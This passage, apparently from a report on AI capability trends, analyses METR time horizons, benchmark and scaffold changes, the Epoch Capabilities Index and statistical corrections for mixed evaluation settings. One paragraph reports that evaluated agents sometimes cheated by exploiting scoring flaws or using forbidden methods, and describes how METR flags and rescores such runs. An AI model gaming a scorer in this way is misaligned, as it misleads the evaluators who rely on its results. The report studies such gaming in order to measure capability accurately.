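Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the formula gives 50% success), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The predicted success rate is then 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks, 33% on two-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

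METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons against model release date. The horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days.

METR trusts this slope more than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but an error shared by all the models doesn't change the slope. METR's forecasts also depend much more on the slope than on the horizons themselves. METR calculates that halving every horizon would delay AI that can do month-long tasks by about seven months, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by almost five years.

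### What changed and what stayed fixed

The definition of the horizon, the use of human time and the logistic curve have stayed the same. Much of the rest has not.

| Setting | Original paper, March 2025 | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | 170 tasks | 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026 |
| Scaffold | Modular for most models, Duet for o1-preview, Triframe for o1 | Mostly ReAct or Triframe |
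| Software that runs the tests | Vivaria | Inspect |
| Runs per task | About 8 | 6 |
| Token budget | 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 million for o3 and GPT-5, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 |

METR gave o1 and o1-preview their own scaffolds because these models seemed to struggle to use tools and act as agents. It also spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time improving the setup for o1 and for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. Some models therefore got more help than others in reaching their best performance.

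The larger token budgets probably matter less than the eightfold difference suggests. METR had set the two-million-token limit high enough that it should not hold agents back, and agents' performance levelled off well before reaching it. METR staff now check after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

METR also looks for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. In the original paper, METR noted that models sometimes used forbidden methods on one task but judged that this did not meaningfully affect the results. A series that never rescored such runs would rise too fast if newer models cheated more often. But if detection improves, rescoring can also lower new scores relative to old ones.

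### How o3 joined the old trend

By the time OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, METR had added new tasks to its collection, clarified instructions and fixed bugs. Results on the revised collection were not comparable with the published trend.

METR solved this by using only one version of the tasks in each chart. To place o3 and o4-mini on the trend line, it ran them on the older tasks from the original paper and used only those results. It retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the revised tasks for a separate comparison.

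o3's horizon was about 1.5 hours, against 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was less than two months older. Two months of progress at the seven-month doubling rate would have lengthened the horizon by about 22%, and the measured increase was about 67%. The older tasks rule out a change of test as the explanation. They don't rule out the larger token budget, because METR had not rerun Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 16 million tokens.

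### The larger suite and the faster trend

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 because the original suite was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated by the end of February. METR also fitted horizons on the new suite for models as old as the first GPT-4, so the new series has its own starting point. METR's website keeps the two versions separate.

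The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons measured on the new suite have recently grown tenfold a year (doubling about every 110 days), compared with 3.3 times a year under the old estimate of a seven-month doubling time. The new suite itself might have created this acceleration, because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

Most of the speedup already appeared in the original suite. When METR fitted a trend to only the models from 2024, the horizon doubled every 104 days, or about three and a half months. The difference between this and the seven-month doubling time therefore comes mainly from which years the trend covers. METR put little weight on the 104-day estimate at the time because it used so few models.

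METR's time-horizon scale could itself have exaggerated the growth in 2024. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated this relationship from the data, using 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for agents hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's.

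On the original suite, Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon of 6 minutes, and o1, from the end of that year, had one of 39 minutes. Difficulty is nearly flat across most of that range, so some of the fast growth in 2024 may reflect the tasks rather than the models. That doesn't explain the growth over the following year, which was well above the flat range. The horizon rose from 39 minutes to 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every four months. This rate is approximate because the 39-minute and 293-minute horizons come from different versions of the suite.

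### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

METR's original paper also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, to check whether the trend held outside METR's own tasks. The horizon doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 212 days on the main suite. The SWE-bench fit covers only six models, from late 2023 through 2024, so the closer comparison is with the main suite's doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models. The SWE-bench doubling time is about a third shorter than that.

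| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grows about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified.

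METR attributes the steep trend on SWE-bench Verified to errors in the human task times. Annotators had only sorted tasks into bands such as "less than 15 minutes", assuming the engineer already knew the code. METR converted that band into 3.9 minutes, but when it timed people on four of these tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. Two tasks in the band from one to four hours took about as long as expected. Underestimating the short tasks made the horizons of the weaker models too short and the trend too steep.

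This error is large enough to explain the whole discrepancy. According to the labels, tasks in the longer band take about 31 times as long as those in the shortest band, but METR measured only a 4-fold difference. Compressing the whole scale by that much would turn a doubling time of 70 days into about 170, which is longer than the 104 days. The calculation relies on only six timed tasks, so it is too rough to use as a correction.

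Scaffolds may also have contributed. METR ran its own suite but took the SWE-bench results from the benchmark's public repository, where different teams submit runs with their own agents. If later models were run with better agents, the SWE-bench horizon would have grown faster than the models improved. METR did not test this, and the errors in the human times are big enough to hide such an effect.

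### Does METR miss progress in products?

METR's critics point out that programmers use models inside products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose developers constantly work to improve them. If these products get more out of a model than METR's general scaffolds do, METR's time horizons are too short. If the products' advantage has been growing, METR also underestimates how fast time horizons are increasing.

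In February 2026, METR tested this with two models on the 1.1 suite. It had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in the simple ReAct loop and for GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. For the test, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the horizons for each. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, which is no reason to prefer either scaffold. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. This favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

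Transcripts showed some reasons for the lack of improvement. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, even though there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes kept following a plan after it had led to a poor solution. On a task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 used most of them on a script that failed to print the answers.

Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, so METR repeated the Opus run with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the horizon barely changed. METR also rescored some correct answers that had lost credit because of stray spaces or line breaks. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex. The researcher thought it might do better but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would be a large gain to miss, since it equals about four months of progress at the recent pace.

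The comparison also somewhat favoured METR's own scaffolds. METR compared each product with whichever of two scaffolds had seemed to work better for that model in preliminary runs, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR described its wrappers around the products as rough, and extra prompts not to give up early might have improved the products' results.

The result may not extend to other tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 did far better in Codex than in Terminus-2, so METR's scaffolds may suit the model better than Terminus-2 does. People also usually check on Claude Code or Codex and redirect it, while METR's agents work alone, so METR's tests leave out much of what the products are for. The test therefore addresses the criticism only for autonomous work by two models from 2025, and it doesn't measure how much more a programmer achieves with the products each year.

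### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fit had included a penalty on large values of β (regularization), which made every curve a little too flat. A flatter curve gives strong models a longer 50% horizon and weak models a shorter one, so the mistake made the trend too steep. According to METR, fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

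A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or a little more than one month of progress at the recent rate. It hardly changes the slope of a trend measured over several years, but it matters more to someone who compares the two latest models or reads a current horizon as a measure of what agents can do.

Recent horizons are this sensitive because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. The 1.1 suite has no task above 30 hours, so the shape of the curve beyond that point depends on results for much shorter tasks. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every task under 15 minutes counted as a success. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% sooner.

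Other defensible choices also shorten the horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Noise in task times makes the horizon too long because the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise and extrapolating backwards, and it considers the adjustment very uncertain. The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from excluding the research problems, all of which have public descriptions and solutions. Opus 4.6 did very well on these problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorised answers.

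The choice of tasks greatly affects the apparent pace of progress between successive models. METR's time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. When METR removes the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 431 minutes, while those of most other models change by no more than 10%. If the same is true of Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by only about half between the two models, which is close to the usual pace of doubling every four months.

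### Above 16 hours

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress even at the recent rate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Measurements above 16 hours are better evidence that a model has exceeded the suite's useful range than of how far it has exceeded it.

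The long-run slope is much more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, traced how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the final trend, including uncertainty from failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

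ErnestScribbler suggests that if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and later models would seem to improve more slowly than they do. Testing this would require data on who attempted which task.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's suite again in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the tests that call for judgement, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks address the 16-hour ceiling, but the open-ended ones change what the suite measures. New horizons should therefore be linked to the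 old trend line only through models with results on both suites.

### Variants in other agent benchmarks

Few other agent benchmarks have had such reruns, and several have changed their contents while keeping most of the name.

The simulated customers in τ-bench deal with a shop or an airline. τ²-bench adds a telecom company whose customers must carry out some of the steps themselves, such as restarting a phone. In OpenAI's results from August 2025, GPT-5 and the earlier o3 were almost level on the two older parts and far apart on the new one:

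| τ²-bench | o3 | GPT-5 | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.8% | 62.6% | −0.10 |
| Retail | 80.2% | 81.1% | 0.06 |
| Telecom | 58.2% | 96.7% | 3.05 |

A series based on the shop and airline parts would show no progress between these models, while one based on telecom would show a large gain. If a series averaged the first two parts and later added telecom, it would mix real improvement with a change of test. The simulated customer is also a language model, so replacing it changes the test conditions even if the tasks stay the same.

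Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, up from 80 in version 1.0, and is harder and more carefully checked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.0% on version 1.0 in Anthropic's tests and 42.8% on version 2.0 with the benchmark's own scaffold, Terminus-2. Joining an earlier model's 1.0 score to a later model's 2.0 score would therefore understate progress, by about 0.3 logits if Claude Sonnet 4.5 is typical.

Many evaluators use only 103 of the 165 public validation questions in GAIA, the test of general assistants that Starace used to compare scaffolds. A model can answer these 103 without opening an attached image, spreadsheet or other file. This text subset has 39, 52 and 12 questions at the three levels of difficulty, against 53, 86 and 26 in the full set. An agent that solves 80%, 60% and 40% of the questions at the three levels would score 63% on the full set and 65% on the text subset. The mix of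 levels thus matters little, but an agent that handles files badly would gain much more from switching to the text subset.

BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and the searches can fill a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. With context management, the scaffold removes or condenses earlier steps so that the agent can continue. Developers have published scores both ways for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, and Kimi K2.5, from the following month:

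| BrowseComp | Without context management | With context management |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% |

Kimi K2.5 leads DeepSeek by 0.37 logits without context management and by 0.36 with it. A chart that compared DeepSeek's score without context management to Kimi's score with it would show a gain of 1.04 logits, nearly three times as much. Since the technique helped both models about equally, using either setting for both models would give a sound comparison.

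### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept the work as at least equal to a professional's. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026.

The two scores describe different kinds of system. The starting point, 2.5%, is an independent score for Manus, a commercial agent that runs on other companies' models. It comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI study that introduced the benchmark. Anthropic announced the end point, 41.3%, under the name of its own model, Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort.

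The change is 3.3 logits, several times the typical effect of a scaffold, so most of it is probably a real improvement in what AI systems can do. The yearly rate for models alone is less certain, because part of the gain may come from the scaffold, the budget or the graders. Anthropic's table also lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, about one logit behind Fable 5.2. If all three ran under the same conditions, that gap is better evidence about the models than the rise from 2.5%. Running a system from the 2025 study under the newer conditions would show how much of that rise came from the change in conditions.

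## Can statistics repair a mixed dataset?

Rerunning every old model in a new setting is expensive, so analysts often try to adjust the existing scores instead. These adjustments work best when some models have scores in several settings, and they fail when each new generation of models has been tested only with new scaffolds.

### How the ECI combines different tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula:

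expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models whose capability is near D. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. One is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability score of 150 has a predicted ARC-AGI score of σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.97), or about 72%, where σ is the logistic function.

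| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The fit uses only the scores, not the release dates, so the method doesn't build in an upward trend. Each model's published value is the average of a range of plausible values, with a 90% interval around it.

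Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150 to set the scale. A setting offset in either model's scores can therefore stretch or compress the whole scale. If an offset in GPT-5's scores made the gap between the two 10% too wide, fixing that gap at 20 points would shrink the gaps between other models by about 9%. Every rate of progress would shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios between rates would not change.

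### Which differences the index removes

Epoch AI fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. It runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. It takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards, such as the one for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores for the other 14, including the knowledge test MMLU, come from developers' reports.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their better results. It relies on its own runs and independent leaderboards to limit this bias, because those results are published whatever the outcome. The benchmarks with developer-reported scores are mostly old, so inflated scores would mainly make early models look more capable and progress look slower.

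METR's time horizons are now one of the 32 outside sources, so agreement between the current index and METR's trend is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two used separate data.

The method deals well with several kinds of mixing. Models can take different tests, as long as enough models take more than one of them to link the tests. The two versions of FrontierMath enter as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, so a change of version doesn't look like a change in the models. Epoch AI also rescales scores to remove the benefit of guessing. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes zero and 62.5% becomes 50%. A similar rescaling accounts for the faulty problems in the first version of FrontierMath.

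When a model has scores on both the old and new versions of FrontierMath, dropping the old score avoids counting nearly the same test twice, but it discards the most direct evidence of how the versions compare in difficulty. The estimate of the old version's difficulty then depends on models that took only that version, and on how well their other scores measure their capability.

The formula has no term for scaffold, token budget or evaluator, so it treats their effects as noise. Epoch AI estimates the amount of noise separately for each benchmark. If a leaderboard mixes many scaffolds, its scores will scatter more widely around the curve, and the fit will give that leaderboard less weight. This helps when the differences are random, but not when newer models consistently have better scaffolds, because the fit can't detect that those models' errors all go in the same direction.

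Another remaining problem is that some models get more tries than others. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and service provider, to capture the upper end of its ability. A model tested in eight settings has more chances of a lucky high score than a model tested in one. Part of the gain from testing more settings is real, since more reasoning effort often improves the answers.

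### The measured rate and its checks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the frontier rate of 0.55 units a year comes from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. In these units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart, compared with 20 points on the present scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. The researchers then changed parts of the analysis:

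| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median rate of 0.54 units a year (0.43 to 0.64) |
| Include models from before 2023 | Rate of 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46) |
| Compare benchmarks that major developers report with those they don't | Capability 0.12 units higher on the reported ones |
| Use another benchmark to fix the scale | Little change in the models' values |

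The 0.12-unit difference equals two to three months of progress, but it is not statistically significant. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

Dropping benchmarks at random shows that the rate doesn't depend on a few unusual tests. It is a poor check for drift in evaluation settings, because drift that affects most benchmarks would remain after some were dropped. The researchers list the evaluation setup as a factor in their robustness tests, but none of the checks they report changes it.

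Epoch AI's September 2026 trend for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. It gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record-setting model. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is six points above the trend, or about five months of progress, but just inside the interval. Some of the gap may come from refitting, since a model's value can shift when Epoch AI adds new data.

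The slower rate of 6 points a year for earlier models depends heavily on where the line begins. Epoch AI starts it with GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the dataset. LLaMA-65B came out 18 days earlier and has a value of 109.7, against 126.2 for GPT-4. Adding it to the published data points raises the earlier rate from 6.4 to 9.8 points a year and reduces the apparent speed-up from 2.2-fold to 1.4-fold. Epoch AI's choice is still reasonable, since LLaMA-65B may count as a record only because the dataset leaves out models from before 2023.

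### Converting an offset into months

Dividing an offset in ECI points by the yearly rate gives the years of progress it could be mistaken for. At 14 points a year, a 3-point offset equals 3/14 of a year of progress, or about 2.6 months. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the same offset equals six months.

An offset of s logits looks like s/α points of capability, where α is the benchmark's slope, because the ECI formula implies that logit(score) = α(C − D). A scaffold that adds 0.6 logits therefore looks like a gain of 7.5 points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, but 2.9 points on one with ARC-AGI's.

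The effect on the index also depends on how many of the model's scores have the offset. Suppose a model has six scores that carry equal weight, each from a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and a better scaffold adds 0.6 logits to some of them:

| Scores with the offset | Rise in the index | Apparent progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of six | 1 point | 0.9 months |
| Three of six | 3 points | 2.6 months |
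| All six | 6 points | 5.1 months |

Offsets of this size matter most for close comparisons. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress, so an offset in either score could reverse their order. The reasoning trend rises by 28 points over two years, so a 3-point offset in the last model's score would be a modest error.

Converting points to months can be slightly off because the measured rate may include the effect of changing settings. If better settings contribute 2 of the 14 points a year, models improve by only 12, and an offset of 3 points equals three months of progress.

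### Keeping one setting

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by using only the scores from one setting. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate the offsets, but has fewer models to compare. Whether losing those models matters depends mainly on the period the remaining ones cover.

Suppose nine models come out at quarterly intervals over two years, and each score has an independent error of 0.2 logits. The standard error of the slope is then 0.10 logits a year. With only the first, middle and last models, it rises to 0.14. With only three successive models, it rises to 0.57, and even a true slope of one logit a year would be hard to distinguish from zero.

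### Correcting a series with bridge runs

If no single setting covers the whole period, bridge runs can link the parts of the period. In the worked example of a false acceleration, a new scaffold that added 0.6 logits to the scores of the last two of five models raised the fitted slope from 1.0 to 1.36.

Suppose the evaluator reruns the third model, which scored 50% in the old scaffold, and it scores 65% in the new one. The correction takes three steps:

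1. Convert the two scores to logits, which gives 0 and 0.62. The estimated offset is 0.62.
2. Subtract 0.62 from the last two models' logits of 1.1 and 1.6. This gives 0.48 and 0.98, or scores of 62% and 73% on the old scale.
3. Refit the line. The slope falls from 1.36 to 0.99, close to the true value.

The corrected slope is less certain than it looks. If the benchmark has 500 tasks, chance alone gives the difference between the two bridge scores a standard error of about 0.13 logits, or less if the same tasks are hard in both runs. The third model may also gain an unusual amount from the new scaffold. Based on Bulut's estimate for Terminal-Bench 2.0, this error has a standard deviation of 0.44 logits. Together, the two sources give a standard error of 0.46 logits.

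The estimated offset is therefore 0.62 with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.5. An error in the offset shifts the last two models together and changes the slope by 0.6 times as much. Running more models in both scaffolds reduces the uncertainty:

| Models run in both scaffolds | Standard error of the offset | Uncertainty added to the yearly slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 logits | 0.27 logits |
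| 4 | 0.23 logits | 0.14 logits |
| 10 | 0.14 logits | 0.09 logits |

With one bridge model, the added uncertainty is nearly as large as the bias of 0.36 that the correction removes. With four bridge models, the correction is clearly worthwhile. Adding tasks would help much less than adding models. With one bridge model, four times as many tasks would lower the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.44. These figures may somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because Bulut's estimate also includes run-to-run variation.

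The bridge models should cover the range of ability in the series. If a scaffold helps weak models more than strong ones, an offset measured only on weak models would be too large for the newest ones, and the corrected trend would be too flat.

### Adding settings to the statistical model

A regression can estimate the trend and the scaffold's effect at the same time:

logit(score) = a + b × date + g × new scaffold

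The last variable is 1 for scores from the new scaffold and 0 for scores from the old one. On the five observed scores in the worked example, this regression gives the correct values, b = 1.0 and g = 0.6, without any bridge runs.

The regression works only because capability in the example rises in a straight line. If the jump at the fourth model had been a real advance, the regression would have removed it as if the scaffold had caused it. An analyst who wants to know whether progress accelerated should not rely on a correction that assumes steady progress.

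The regression is also less precise, because the new scaffold appears only with later models. Adding the scaffold term multiplies the standard error of the slope by 1/√(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between date and scaffold. In the example R² is 0.75, so the standard error doubles, from 0.13 to 0.25 logits a year.

Bridge runs, which test the same model in both settings, make a safer regression possible. The analyst estimates a capability for each model and an offset for each setting, then fits a trend line to the capabilities. A jump in capability between two models no longer affects the estimated offset, because that estimate comes from the bridge runs.

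#### A separate test for each setting

An analyst can also enter each setting into the ECI formula as its own benchmark. SWE-bench Verified would then have one difficulty and slope for an old scaffold and another for a new one. If the new scaffold adds 0.6 logits for every model and the benchmark's slope is 0.1, the new entry's difficulty should be six points lower. Unlike a single offset, separate slopes can also capture a scaffold benefit that shrinks steadily as models improve.

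The drawback is that each entry has fewer scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A new setting with only a few low scores would have the same problem.

The entries also need enough scores connecting them to the rest of the data. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index is not comparable with the public one because too few scores connect the internal and public data. Even a well-connected entry's estimated difficulty depends on the other tests, so part of the drift would remain if those tests had also switched to better scaffolds.

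#### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model assumes that the offsets of different settings come from a common distribution, and it learns the spread of that distribution from the data. Estimates based on little evidence move toward the average, while well-measured ones stay close to their original values. The ECI already treats the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels this way. A version with setting effects could use:

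expected score = σ(α(C − D) + u)

Here u is the offset of the setting that produced the score. Suppose offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. The model then multiplies each measured offset by 0.3² / (0.3² + standard error²). The single bridge run in the example has a standard error of 0.46, so this factor is 30%. The estimate shrinks from 0.62 to 0.19 logits, and the corrected slope is 1.25 instead of 0.99. With four bridge models and the same average offset, the estimate is 0.39 logits and the slope is 1.12.

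Shrinking offset estimates toward zero makes them more accurate on average across many settings, because most very large estimates are partly luck. But it can distort a trend if newer scaffolds are usually better, because some of their advantage then remains in the slope. The analyst could let the average offset depend on the scaffold's age, but estimating that relationship requires enough data on old models in new scaffolds, or new models in old ones.

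Hierarchical models don't make up for missing links, which is why Hardy and colleagues could estimate the typical difference between scaffolds only very roughly.

### Refitting without each source

Leaving out one source at a time shows which data a trend depends on. For the ECI, an analyst could refit the index three times, leaving out the developer-reported scores, the outside leaderboards, or the agent benchmarks. If the measured rate of progress fell sharply without the agent benchmarks, the reason could be better scaffolds or faster progress on agent tasks, and the refit couldn't separate the two.

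Meng and colleagues used this kind of check in *CurveShift*, which studied whether newer models had improved more on hard programming problems than on easier ones. The extra gain was 0.45 logits in the full data. It fell to 0.15 when they left out OpenAI's models, but stayed between 0.44 and 0.55 when they left out any other single developer's. A single average would not have shown how much the result depends on OpenAI's models.

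A stable result doesn't prove that the settings had no effect. If every source adopted better scaffolds at the same pace, all the refits would give the same wrong slope.

### When models and scaffolds improve together

*CurveShift* identifies a case where none of these adjustments can separate the two causes. Evaluators almost never run models released after September 2024 in scaffolds from before that date. If an analyst restricts METR's data for the hardest tasks to a single scaffold that spans both periods, only one later model remains, and it isn't a reasoning model.

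If every new model is run with a new scaffold and every old model with an old one, the variables for model generation and scaffold generation are identical, so any split of the improvement between them fits the scores equally well. In a regression with a scaffold term, the standard error of the model effect contains the factor 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in model generation explained by the other variables. This factor grows without bound as R² approaches 1.

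The analyst then needs an outside assumption, and can try several values for the drift in settings and report how the conclusion changes. If better settings added between 0 and 3 points a year to the ECI, the true rate for reasoning models would be between 11 and 14 points a year.

The same approach can test whether a drift in settings could explain the whole acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year. Changes in settings would have to add 8 points a year more in the reasoning period than before. That is 0.64 logits a year on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 1.7 on one with ARC-AGI's, and it would have to happen across the index. Scaffolds may well explain part of the acceleration, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because many of the benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, don't use one.

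### A programming test without scaffolds

Meng and colleagues avoided the issue by using LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. The model reads a problem and writes the code, with no tools and no loop of actions. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, which the contests had sorted into easy, medium and hard.

The researchers wanted to know whether models released since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, do better on hard problems than their general improvement predicts. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, then held it fixed and fitted the results on the hard problems:

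logit(success) = α × ability + problem effect + δ × new model

The problem effect allows some hard problems to be harder than others. The last variable is 1 for models from the later period, so δ is their extra gain on hard problems.

The data could not determine α and δ together. When the researchers tried to estimate both, even the sign of δ depended on where the calculation started, so they fixed α at several values and reported δ for each. With α at 1, meaning that hard problems separate models as sharply as the others do, the extra gain δ was 0.40 logits after correcting for a small bias in the method. A gain of that size would raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. With α at 0.83, their best estimate of α, δ was 0.74 logits. δ fell to zero only when α reached about 1.22.

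Resampling problems gives a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.67 for the gain of 0.40, and resampling models gives 0.09 to 0.60. Resampling whole model families gives an interval that includes zero, so the result may not extend to other developers.

LiveCodeBench uses no scaffold, but other settings still differ between models. Most older models had ten attempts at each problem, while the reasoning models had one. To check whether this could explain the result, Meng and colleagues counted a hard problem as solved if an older model succeeded in any of its ten attempts. The older models' success rate rose only from 3.8% to 7.0%, against 27.6% for newer models with a single attempt. After allowing for the extra attempts, the estimated gain was still 0.57 logits.

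Newer models also use more computation within each attempt. The researchers count this computation as part of the deployed model, so their result doesn't separate better training from longer reasoning.

### Does the result carry over to agents?

The agent data show a similar pattern. On METR tasks that take people more than four hours, success rates rose by 21 percentage points a year in the later period, while a statistical model with a single rising ability predicts about 13. On SWE-bench, the extra gain on hard tasks was positive but not statistically significant.

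Meng and colleagues conclude that at least part of the pattern reflects the models and not their scaffolds. This is convincing for contest problems, because models can make an extra gain on hard LiveCodeBench problems without a scaffold. It is uncertain for agents on METR's long tasks, which also require gathering information, using tools and recovering from mistakes. The researchers limit their result to hard problems that need only short reasoning.

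An analyst who subtracts a LiveCodeBench trend from an agent trend and attributes the rest to the scaffold needs two further assumptions. The first is that models improve equally fast on contest problems and agent tasks, and the second is that a scaffold helps every model by the same amount. The experiments on GAIA and CORE-Bench contradict the second assumption, since changing the scaffold helped some models far more than others.

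*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how well different scores predict METR's time horizons for models left out of the fit. Its index combining multiple benchmarks explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have. The comparison used few models, but it suggests that one programming benchmark can be a poor substitute for another, even when both measure agents.

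A better test would run old and new models in both old and new scaffolds. Many closed models from before September 2024 can't be tested this way because their developers no longer offer them. Older open-weight models are still available, but Meng and colleagues consider them too weak for this comparison, and none of them come from the developers that account for most of the gain.

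## What should a capability time series record and publish?

An analyst can correct for a change of setting only if someone recorded the setting. Several projects now offer standard ways to record settings, and each would have caught some of the errors that distort capability trends.

### Labelling the test

Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to replace the usual bare label of model, benchmark and score. Their label for a test has five levels:

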